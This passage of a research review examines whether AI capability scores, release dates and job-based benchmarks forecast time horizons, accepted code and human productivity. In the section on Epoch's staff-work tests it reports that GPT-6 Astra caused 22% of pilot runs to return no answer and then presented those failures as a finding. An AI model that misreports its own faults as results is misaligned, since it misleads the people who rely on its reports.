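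They repeated this with single benchmarks in place of the combined capability score. Only 18 of their 38 benchmarks had at least five models in common with METR's data, and the median R² for those 18 was 0.62. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75. SWE-bench Verified predicted worse than guessing the average, although METR's tasks are mostly about software. Six benchmarks beat the capability score, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but none of the six had more than 13 models, about half as many as the capability score had. Because each benchmark covered different models, the R² values are not strictly comparable. The capability score's clearest advantage is that it is available for more models.

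The fitted line converts a capability score C into a time horizon in minutes:

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-4 (C = 1.60) and GPT-5 (C = 2.65), this gives

GPT-4: exp(3.69 × 1.60 − 4.58) = exp(1.32) ≈ 3.8 minutes

GPT-5: exp(3.69 × 2.65 − 4.58) = exp(5.20) ≈ 181 minutes

METR estimates GPT-4's time horizon at 4.0 minutes. For GPT-5, its explanatory page gives about 137 minutes. The later METR results that Donahue lists give 203 minutes, with an interval of 114 to 407. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 between the two GPT-5 estimates. The conversion for GPT-5 falls between these estimates, so its error is no larger than the effect of changing the tasks.

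An error of only 0.1 in capability, C, changes the predicted time horizon by 45%. The ten best models in Ho and colleagues' data were within about 0.2 of each other in C, which corresponds to a factor of two in time horizon.

### Release date as a rival predictor of time horizons

Donahue's data can be used to test whether capability scores predict time horizon better than release date does, since they include all three for 19 models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. Donahue fitted a line that predicts the logarithm of the time horizon from the capability score. The last column shows the results of fitting the same kind of line with release date instead.

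| Models | R² from capability score | R² from release date |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.946 | 0.934 |
| The 14 released since o1-preview | 0.977 | 0.940 |

Release date does almost as well as the capability score across all 19 models, probably because METR mainly measures models at or near the frontier. The score has a clearer advantage among the 14 newer models, where it typically misses by about 17%, compared with 29% for date. Adding date to the score barely improves that fit. These figures measure the fit to models already in the data, so errors on new models would probably be larger.

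### Predictions made before METR's results

The ECI was less successful at ranking three models released within a month of each other. In *Epoch Data Shows Gemini 3 Pro Leads with 4.9-Hour Time Horizon*, Mordi reports the predictions that Epoch AI made from the ECI, using a relationship with an R² of 0.92. METR later measured the models, and Donahue lists the results.

| Model | Predicted from the ECI | METR's measurement | METR's 95% interval |
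|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 hours | 3.7 hours | 2.3 to 6.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 hours | 5.9 hours | 3.2 to 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.7 |

The model with the longest predicted horizon had the shortest measured one. METR's change of tasks may explain some of the gap between predicted and measured horizons, but a general upward shift would not change the order of the models. The low prediction for Claude fits the finding that Claude models do better at software than expected from their general scores. However, METR's intervals overlap so much that the true order is uncertain.

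Claude Mythos Preview allowed a test further beyond the existing data. On 7 April 2026, before METR had published a result for the model, Donahue used the line for the 14 newer models to predict that its time horizon would be about 16 hours. Predictions from six single benchmarks had a median of 10.5 hours. The line based on release date gives about 11 hours for a model released that day.

METR's estimate was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. This favours the capability score only weakly, because the interval includes all three predictions. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest.

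The prediction also depended on the shape of the curve and on the capability scale. When Donahue fitted six different curves to all 19 models, the predictions for Mythos Preview ranged from 7.7 to 27.1 hours. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used scores from Anthropic's own version of the index, read off a chart the company had published. The fit was even closer, with an R² above 0.99, but the prediction was 40.3 hours, two and a half times Donahue's.

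Time horizons at an 80% success rate are a better check, because they are short enough for METR to measure. METR's figure for Mythos Preview was 3.1 hours. Donahue had predicted about 2.7 hours, and the prediction from Anthropic's index was 5.5 hours.

That second prediction may be less wrong than it looks. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a follow-up by the same consultant, points out that METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview, whereas Anthropic's score was for the version it launched in April. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests. Donahue's prediction also used scores from the launch version, so its closeness to METR's figure could be partly luck.

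Anthropic's index also changed between the two posts. Anthropic calculated Opus 4.8's score at release from 11 evaluations, down from 25 at earlier launches, and the scores of older models shifted slightly. Refitting the line lowered the 50% prediction for Mythos Preview from 40.3 to 33.8 hours and the 80% prediction from 5.5 to 4.6 hours.

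## Forecasting performance on paid work

Capability scores forecast METR's time horizons fairly well, but time horizons come from tests with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Several groups have built benchmarks from paid work, hoping these would forecast useful work better than general tests do. Checking this requires a field outcome, meaning a result from work that somebody needed done, such as a code change merged into a live project. Most of the available studies instead compare one test with another.

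### Three benchmarks built from jobs

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents test digital work other than programming. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed all three for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

OpenAI built GDPval from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. It chose 44 occupations that people do largely on computers, and experts wrote 30 tasks for each. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a price quote that follows World Health Organization standards. Experts compare the model's output with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

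The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed on Upwork, for an average of about $600 each. The projects include product animations, music arrangements and interior designs, so graders have to judge the results by looking or listening. The graders decide whether a reasonable client would find the model's version at least as good as the freelancer's.

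Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the tasks in APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor. The model has to find the relevant information among duplicate files and material about unrelated clients. An AI judge then checks its answer against a list of facts. The task writers used AI models to help make the tasks harder, so the tasks may not be typical of work in those professions.

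| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 480 |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Grader | Human experts | Human experts | AI judge with a rubric |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% at launch in late 2025 and still below 5% by mid-2026, according to HRD's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*. All of these outcomes are test results. The freelance projects count as tests because no client received the model's version.

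GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties, so when graders had a preference, they chose the model's work 70% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, from about the same period, had the top scores on the other two benchmarks. Models of the same generation therefore scored from 4% to 74% on "real work", and a forecaster can't treat any of these figures as the share of paid work that AI can do.

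Some of the gap comes from how the benchmarks are set up. The first runs of the Remote Labor Index gave models one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The organisers later improved both, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%. APEX-Agents requires models to manage 79 special-purpose tools, and Brand and Burnham suspect that models would do better just writing code. GDPval has a flaw that could instead raise scores. About 5% of its tasks assume a date that has now passed, so a model asked to analyse the energy market in early 2025 can look up what happened.

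The choice of occupations is also open to dispute. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that a test of frontier models should cover the fields where those models will matter most, rather than those with the largest share of GDP. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, so even an overall score for valuable work can mislead a buyer who needs a model for one kind of work.

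### What high scores would mean

Brand and Burnham expect progress on the three benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. This is their judgment, since they had no measure of usefulness to compare the scores with. They do not think high scores would mean AI could take over whole jobs. In all three benchmarks, the model receives one fixed set of instructions and hands in one result. It never has to find out what a client wants, respond to feedback or take account of a company's policies. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply all the necessary material and nothing else.

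They predict that workers would spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking the results, as programmers already do.

Tests of paid work add less to a forecast if general benchmarks can predict their scores. Zhu predicted GDPval scores from other benchmarks with an R² of 0.88, which leaves about 12% of the variation for noise and anything else specific to GDPval.

### EconEvals and the value of matching the occupation

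Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, built a much broader suite called EconEvals. It follows O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of 1,016 occupations, 18,796 tasks and 2,087 "detailed work activities", such as writing computer code or maintaining medical records.

The researchers started with 4.5 million real conversations between people and chatbots. They searched for the conversations most similar to each activity, then used language models to remove those that didn't match the activity, along with homework and jokes. This produced at least 50 requests for each of 143 activities, or 7% of all the activities.

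The researchers generated requests to cover the rest. GPT-5-mini played a worker sharing a chatbot prompt that had saved 90–100% of the time on a task. GPT-5.2 then checked whether a person in that job would do that and whether the prompt contained enough information to answer. If the prompt failed, the researchers asked for prompts that saved progressively less time until one passed.

They ran ten models on 226 benchmarks of 50 requests each. Of these, 143 covered activities with real requests. The other 83 used synthetic requests, with 40 covering activities and 43 covering all but one of GDPval's occupations. The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o3, o4-mini, gpt-oss-120b, three sizes of Gemini 2.5, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. An AI judge compared each answer with one from o3-mini and rated it much better, better, the same, worse or much worse.

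EconEvals scores had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupation. Wan and colleagues used Spearman's version:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With ten models, a correlation of 0.67 means a model's two ranks typically differ by a little over two places.

General capability benchmarks also predicted GDPval. EconEvals matched or beat them in most cases, though only seven of nine comparisons were statistically significant. This modestly favours tests that match the occupation. However, the comparison did not include release date or training compute, and GDPval is itself a test.

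Ten models are too few for a precise estimate. For a single occupation, a correlation of 0.67 across ten models has a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.92. Averaging over 43 occupations reduces the noise from individual tasks, but the ten models are the same for every occupation, so a different ten could give a different average. Wan and colleagues also favoured cheaper models and left out some expensive frontier models, which forecasters usually care about most.

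The models ranked in similar orders across activities, which limits what an occupation-specific test can add. If the best model at drafting reports is also the best at giving technical advice, a forecaster loses little by using either test for both. The activities differed more in how well they distinguished between models. Tasks that involved advising or instructing people did this well, while record-keeping tasks hardly did.

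The AI judge is another source of doubt. Of the 37 activity benchmarks with a statistically significant leader, gpt-oss-120b led 35, ahead of OpenAI's flagship reasoning model o3. It may have been better at everyday work, but a judge biased toward its style or format would have produced the same pattern. The correlation with GDPval reduces this doubt somewhat, because GDPval's standard method uses human graders.

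EconEvals also differs from real work in using synthetic requests. On the 20 activities with both synthetic and real requests, scores from the two correlated at an average of 0.67. EconEvals scores therefore correlated with GDPval scores about as strongly as scores from synthetic requests did with scores from real ones.

The main advantage of EconEvals is its low cost. The researchers estimate that its synthetic requests for GDPval's occupations cost less than $1,000, compared with at least $500,000 for GDPval's own tasks. They acknowledge that GDPval's tasks are higher quality and test whole products, such as a legal brief, where EconEvals might test only the legal research.

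### How much time models could save

Wan and colleagues also estimated exposure, the share of working time that current models could save on each task. They had a language model simulate a worker, divide a task into steps and estimate how long each step takes. They then gave it a chatbot's answer to a sample request and had it estimate the time saved on each step. In one example, a programmer would save 25 of 45 minutes on outlining an algorithm and 10 of 45 on studying the existing code. They ran each simulation three times and took the median.

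They estimated that models could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half the tasks in 46.6% of occupations. An older method, in which a language model rates tasks against a fixed list of AI capabilities, gave 68.7%. The new estimate is lower partly because going through the steps reveals obstacles, most commonly physical work, but also privacy rules and company systems that a chatbot cannot access.

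The researchers then compared exposure with a field outcome, records of how people use Claude. Of the 7,159 exposed tasks, meaning those on which models could save at least a quarter of the time, 5,681 (79.4%) had little or no Claude use. If the comparison covered most of O\*NET, exposed tasks were still more likely to have significant use, at 21% compared with roughly 5% of unexposed tasks (539 tasks).

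These figures measure which tasks people use AI for, not which model does them best, so they can't show whether benchmark scores are a better guide than release date. The time savings are a language model's estimates, not measurements from trials with human workers. A task that is rare on Claude.ai may be common on another company's chatbot.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Software allows a more direct comparison because open-source projects already have maintainers who decide whether work is good enough. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a maintainer either merges it or asks for revisions. SWE-bench Verified uses real problems from such projects but grades solutions with automated tests.

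In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the twelve SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the changes, which addressed 95 problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

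METR used that 68% to adjust for strict or inconsistent reviewing. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, or 35 points without the adjustment. Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others failed to fix the problem or broke other code.

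Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests can reject a different but correct solution. METR found little of this in its sample. Maintainers reviewed some of the changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found a valid change for only one problem.

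A constant gap between test scores and merge rates would not harm a forecast much, because a curve fitted to past models would account for it, but a widening gap would make the forecast increasingly optimistic. The evidence that the gap is widening is weak. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

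METR's data also can't show whether test scores predict maintainers' decisions better than release date does, because both rank the five models identically. In order of release, the models passed the tests on 30, 51, 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 problems. The last three are almost tied, yet GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models, a difference that neither its test score nor its release date would have predicted.

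Real maintainers made the decisions, but the decisions were hypothetical, so this measure falls between a test result and a real-world outcome. The maintainers had none of their usual automatic checks, the problems were old, and the models could not respond to comments. METR notes that better prompting or a round of feedback might fix many of the faults.

### FrontierCode

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has turned the maintainer's standard into a benchmark. According to its *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 leading open-source developers wrote the tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The grading combines automated tests with rubrics for code quality, scope and style.

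Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, introduced a harder version of the FrontierCode benchmark with tasks from 55% more projects. A score is a weighted total of rubric items, but a solution that fails any "blocking" criterion gets zero. Many criteria test whether the model does what the instructions only imply. For example, a request may describe a bug in one place when the same bug exists elsewhere, and a thorough programmer would fix both.

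| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The eight models' scores span 11 points on the old version and 28 on the new one. Their rankings are similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.83, but SWE-2 fell from third to sixth. The old scores would have identified the two leaders, but not how far ahead they were on larger and less fully specified tasks.

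FrontierCode scores are test results, because no project had to maintain the code. The standard may also be stricter than maintainers' usual practice. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because Cognition's audits found faults in the original. A score of 45% therefore does not mean that maintainers would merge 45% of the model's work. Outsiders have also had trouble checking the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* gives the verdict "not enough info".

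### The newest models on one employer's work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, judging the results by the standards it applies to employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the October round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the rubric items. GPT-6 Astra did not average higher than Fable 5.1, although it ranked higher on the ECI at the time.

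Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite receiving many examples of Epoch's graphics. Models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment.

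Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led the ECI. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had just set an ECI record of 174. That is 8 points above Fable 5.1, or about half a year of progress at the recent rate.

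A large gain in capability can leave a pass-or-fail result unchanged when the work has to meet every requirement. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 65%, the model completes the whole task about 1% of the time. At 90%, it completes the task 35% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how a steadily rising average can precede a sudden rise in usable work. This may help explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, where graders judge a whole project at once.

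The rubric results come from a test, although the tasks resemble the staff's real work. Epoch's October report also includes one result from the work itself. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the evaluation and now partly automates it in its daily work. Dropping tasks once models can do them keeps the average score down, so the average could stay flat over several rounds even if AI was taking over more of the work.

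## Forecasting what people achieve with a model

In tests of paid work, the model usually gets the task directly and graders judge its output, whereas at work a person normally decides what to ask and what to do with the answer. An uplift study compares what people achieve with and without a model. Researchers also use this design to test whether models help novices with hazardous biology. If a study also gives different people different models, a forecaster can check whether newer, larger or higher-scoring models help more.

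### Thirteen models and 500 professionals

For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and gave them tasks from their own professions, such as evaluating vendor contracts or making slides. The average task took about 26 minutes. Merali randomly assigned each person one of 13 language models or no AI. Experts graded the work out of 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the $15 payment.

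Access to any model raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9 and earnings per minute, before bonuses, from $0.69 to $1.24, an 81% increase. The time savings behind that increase were much smaller. People without AI took about 1,600 seconds on average, and AI users finished about 100 seconds sooner, or 143 after adjusting for the task. Neither time difference was statistically significant.

Earnings per minute can rise this much because a few very fast workers have a large effect on the average. If two people each spend 30 minutes on a $15 task, each earns $0.50 a minute. If one takes 5 minutes and the other 55, the average time is still 30 minutes, but they earn an average of $1.64 a minute.

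Merali then tested whether the choice of model mattered, using release date and training compute as predictors. Merali measured release date in months since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The slope for the log of task time was −0.0069 per month, so using a model released a year later cut task time by 1 − exp(12 × −0.0069), or about 8%.

| Outcome | Per year of release date | Per tenfold compute |
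|---|---|---|
| Task time | −8% (p ≈ 0.04) | −6% (p ≈ 0.31) |
| Grade on analytical tasks | +0.38 points (p < 0.01) | −0.03 points (p ≈ 0.85) |
| Grade on tasks needing other tools | +0.05 points (not significant) | −0.02 points (not significant) |
| People included | AI users and control group | AI users only |

The two columns cover different people, which may be partly why release date looks like the better predictor. The date column includes the control group, with a release date of month zero, so its slopes partly measure the benefit of having any AI. If all models were equally good, each raising grades by 0.8 points, and all came out 20 months after ChatGPT, the fitted line would still rise by 0.04 points a month. That is more than the slope of 0.032 points a month that Merali found for analytical tasks.

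AI helped less with tasks that needed other tools, such as making a Gantt chart and emailing it. Access to a model raised earnings including bonuses by $0.34 a minute on these tasks, compared with $1.58 on analytical tasks. The models had little access to tools, so the trial probably underestimates what current agents could do. The time people took also seemed to fall more slowly with newer models on these tasks, by 4.8% a year compared with 10.7% on analytical tasks. With controls for people's backgrounds and skills, the rates were 9.6% and 10.4%, so the trends may not really differ.

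### The split between compute and algorithms

Merali attributes 56% of the yearly time savings to larger training compute and 44% to better algorithms. The calculation starts from the total yearly reduction in log time and subtracts the part due to compute, which grew about sixfold a year:

total: 12 × 0.0069 = 0.083

compute: log₁₀(6.2) × 0.0608 = 0.048

algorithms: 0.083 − 0.048 = 0.035

These figures give a split of 58% to 42%, which also appears in the paper's discussion. The small discrepancy matters much less than the uncertainty in the compute slope. The 95% interval for the effect of a tenfold increase in compute runs from a 16% cut in task time to a 6% increase. Even if the total were known exactly, compute's share could be anywhere from about −50% to 170%.

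The subtraction also combines a slope for AI users with one that includes the control group. If some of the total comes from having any AI at all, the remainder does not measure algorithmic progress. The compute slope also depends on the control variables used. On analytical tasks, adding the full set reduced the saving per tenfold increase in compute from about 5% to 1%.

### Better output, but no better assisted work

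For the analytical tasks, Merali also had experts grade 109 responses that 11 of the models produced without human help. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised the model's grade by 0.51 points, and the best models averaged above 6. People averaged 3.5 without AI and 4.3 with it, but those who used models with more training compute did not get higher grades.

Random variation is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the 95% interval for the slope of assisted work runs from about −0.33 to 0.27 points, well below 0.51. People with weak models raised the score from about 3.5 for the model's output to 4.3 for their submitted work. People with the strongest models also scored 4.3, although the model alone could have scored 5 or 6. Merali concludes that people can improve output only when it is slightly better than their own. Another possibility is that people asked for help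 with only part of the task and never saw the model's best answer.

Merali did not test benchmark scores as a predictor, so this trial can't show whether they forecast AI-assisted work better than compute or release date does. Replacing compute with each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be easy, but the result would probably be too noisy to settle the question. Compute explained only 0.2% of the variation in AI users' times before adjustment for the task. About 2,400 AI users would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 6% reduction in time per tenfold increase in compute, and this analysis had 316. Distinguishing between two predictors that rise together would require even more users.

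### Translation

Compute had a much clearer effect in an earlier trial with 300 professional translators (Merali 2024, also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*). They worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text without AI, then five more either with one of 13 models or with no AI. Each text took about ten minutes.

A tenfold increase in training compute cut translation time by 12.3% and raised grades by 0.25 points out of 7. Both effects were highly significant. The translation trial had more tasks per person, which made the estimates more precise. Translation also leaves users less to do, because they can paste in the whole text and get back a complete draft. A consultant may have to explain the problem, combine several answers and decide what to leave out.

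A tenfold increase in training compute reduced working time by 21.1% for translators who had been slower than the median on the first text, but by only 4.9% for the faster ones. A forecast based on the average saving would be far too optimistic for a company that employs mostly fast translators.

### Benchmark questions with a user in between

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) studied the effect of users more directly by turning 396 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark into conversations. The questions covered mathematics, physics and moral judgment. Users saw a question, discussed it with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and chose an answer. Some had to try the question themselves first, while others could go straight to the chatbot.

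Working alone, GPT-4o was on average 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B. When people used the models, the gap shrank to 9 points for those who went straight to the chatbot and 5 for those who tried the question first. Benchmark scores still identified the better model, while release date would have favored Llama, which came out about two months later. But a buyer relying on the scores would have expected GPT-4o to help users far more than it did.

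Many leaderboards require a model to answer with a single letter, which gives it no room to work through a mathematics problem. When the researchers tested the model alone in this way, its accuracy differed from that of users by an average of 21 points. The average difference fell to 10 points when they let the model answer freely and then extracted its choice. A forecaster can therefore predict users' accuracy better from the same questions by letting the model answer as it would for a user.

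Even the better method only weakly predicted which questions users would get right. Across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy on its own and users' accuracy was about 0.45. Noise from the small number of users per question can't explain this weak correlation, which would have been 0.88 or higher if users had simply reproduced the model's results. The correlation with users' improvement over working alone was only about 0.27.

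Only 34% of the conversations followed the pattern that a benchmark assumes, in which the user copies the question almost exactly, the model answers, and the user submits that answer. The researchers examined conversations in which users got a question wrong that GPT-4o always answered correctly alone. In 64% of them, the model gave a wrong answer or no clear answer. Users had often left out essential information or asked a related but different question.

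Users also corrected some of the models' mistakes, especially Llama's, which is one reason the gap between the models shrank. AI helped more often than it hurt. Among people who first tried a question alone, using AI led them to correct 54% of their wrong answers and change 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

Recruiting users is expensive, so Chang and colleagues also trained a language model on real conversations to simulate them. On new questions, the simulated users' accuracy had a correlation of 0.63 with real users' accuracy for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama. Testing the models alone with free-text answers gave correlations of 0.49 and 0.61, so simulation helped considerably for GPT-4o but hardly at all for Llama. The same two models appeared in the training data, so this does not show that simulated users can forecast results for a new model.

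### Medical self-diagnosis

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found a larger loss in a randomized trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants imagined having the symptoms described in a written scenario. They had to name relevant medical conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Each person used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except in the control group, where people used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

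Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, significantly worse than the control group. The models chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

Information was lost at two points in the conversations. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message was incomplete, and users supplied more of the symptoms later in only seven of those. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but they also mentioned many wrong ones, and users were not much better than chance at choosing among them. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those in users' final answers.

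Scores on MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, did not predict these failures. The researchers selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The models' accuracy on these questions was largely uncorrelated with users' results across scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the benchmark questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

Simulated patients were little better at predicting real users' results. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real users, and their success rates across scenarios were unrelated to real users' rates. They only weakly predicted real users' choice of action. This simulation used only prompting, whereas the more successful one in *ChatBench* was trained on real conversations.

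The trial gives stronger evidence about the gap between models and users than about how models compare with each other. It tested only three models, all from the same period, and the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. Reasoning models may do better with users, but higher exam scores alone would not be good evidence that they do.

### Experienced software developers

METR's first trial with software developers shows that even experts can misjudge how much a capable model will help. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used a code editor with Claude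 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Economists and machine-learning experts predicted reductions of 39% and 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had shortened them by 20%. These models did well on programming benchmarks, but those benchmarks didn't compare them with people who already knew a large project thoroughly. The researchers warn against applying the result to other settings or later models.

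METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned for the second | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new to the second | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Higher scores and later release dates would both predict the change among returning developers, so it can't show which predicts better. Both later intervals also include zero.

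METR believes the new figures probably understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. Some participants worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made it hard to record the time spent on each task.

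Suppose AI shortens half of a developer's tasks by 10% and the other half by 60%. The overall saving is 35% if the tasks are equally long, but a trial would measure only 10% if the developer withheld all the tasks that AI shortens by 60%. As models improve, developers are likely to withhold more tasks, so measured savings could level off while true savings keep growing. Benchmark scores would then look like a poor predictor because the outcome data are faulty.

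METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) interprets the evidence as showing a material speed-up from newer models, but calls this kind of trial unreliable. An alternative is to ask people directly, as METR (2026) did when it surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they create with AI. The survey asked about value because AI may lead people to take on different tasks as well as finish the same ones sooner. But the first trial showed that such self-reports can be far from measured results.

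Another approach is to work backwards from output. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic models, Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' total output. Others at METR disagree with this estimate, which assumes that a line of code is as valuable as before. The estimate also covers only one company, so researchers can't use it to compare predictors across models.

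### Ratings and results

Benchmarks seemed to predict human judgments much better in a study by Meta and university researchers. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing* (Schaeffer, Koura et al., 2025) compared scores on 160 benchmarks with ratings from more than 2,000 people. The raters compared a response or conversation from a Llama 2 chat model with one from GPT-3.5 and said which they preferred. Scores on most benchmarks correlated strongly with these preferences. The main exceptions were ratings for safety and for resisting harmful or dishonest requests, which tended to fall as benchmark scores rose.

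The study had only four models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Meta trained all four on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size and might have predicted the ratings just as well as the benchmarks did. With four models, a benchmark has a one-in-24 chance of matching the raters' order by luck. Across 160 independent benchmarks, that would produce about seven perfect matches.

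Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted each model's ratings from a formula fitted to the other three. The predictions were fairly accurate, but the formula used about 150 benchmark scores as inputs and was fitted to only three models. The researchers caution against generalising from it. The raters judged finished responses, so their own skill at using a model had little effect on the result.

Ratings become less reliable when people know, or think they know, which model they are using. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Some participants read an introductory page that described their model accurately, while others read one that presented it as a stronger or weaker model. Participants then used the model to generate an image, write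 a message to a potential employer and invent funny acronyms.

The quality of participants' work rose with the true level of the model (coefficient 0.44, p = 0.0006) and did not depend significantly on how the model was described to them. People who had been promised a stronger model rated it higher before using it, and this gap narrowed after they used it but did not disappear. How much people changed their ratings depended on whether the model had met their expectations (coefficients of about 0.5 on two rating scales), but the quality of their work did not predict the change.

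A weak link between benchmark scores and user satisfaction may therefore be due to problems with the satisfaction data. The quality result is also more favorable to benchmarks than Merali's consulting trial, because Morabito and colleagues ranked the models by a public leaderboard. But the higher-ranked models were also newer, so release date would have predicted the same order.

GPT-5 graded the work, even though it was one of the six models. Its grades agreed with human grades about as well as the human grades agreed with each other, but both correlations were low, at about 0.3. For work produced with GPT models, the agreement between GPT-5's grades and the human grades was not statistically significant.

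### Why better models help in some cases and not others

A simple formula can explain much of the difference between these studies. Let s be the probability that a user gives the model the information it needs, m the probability that the model then answers correctly, and a the probability that the user accepts a correct answer. If any of these steps fails, the user may still succeed without help, with probability u. The overall probability of success is

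sma + (1 − sma)u

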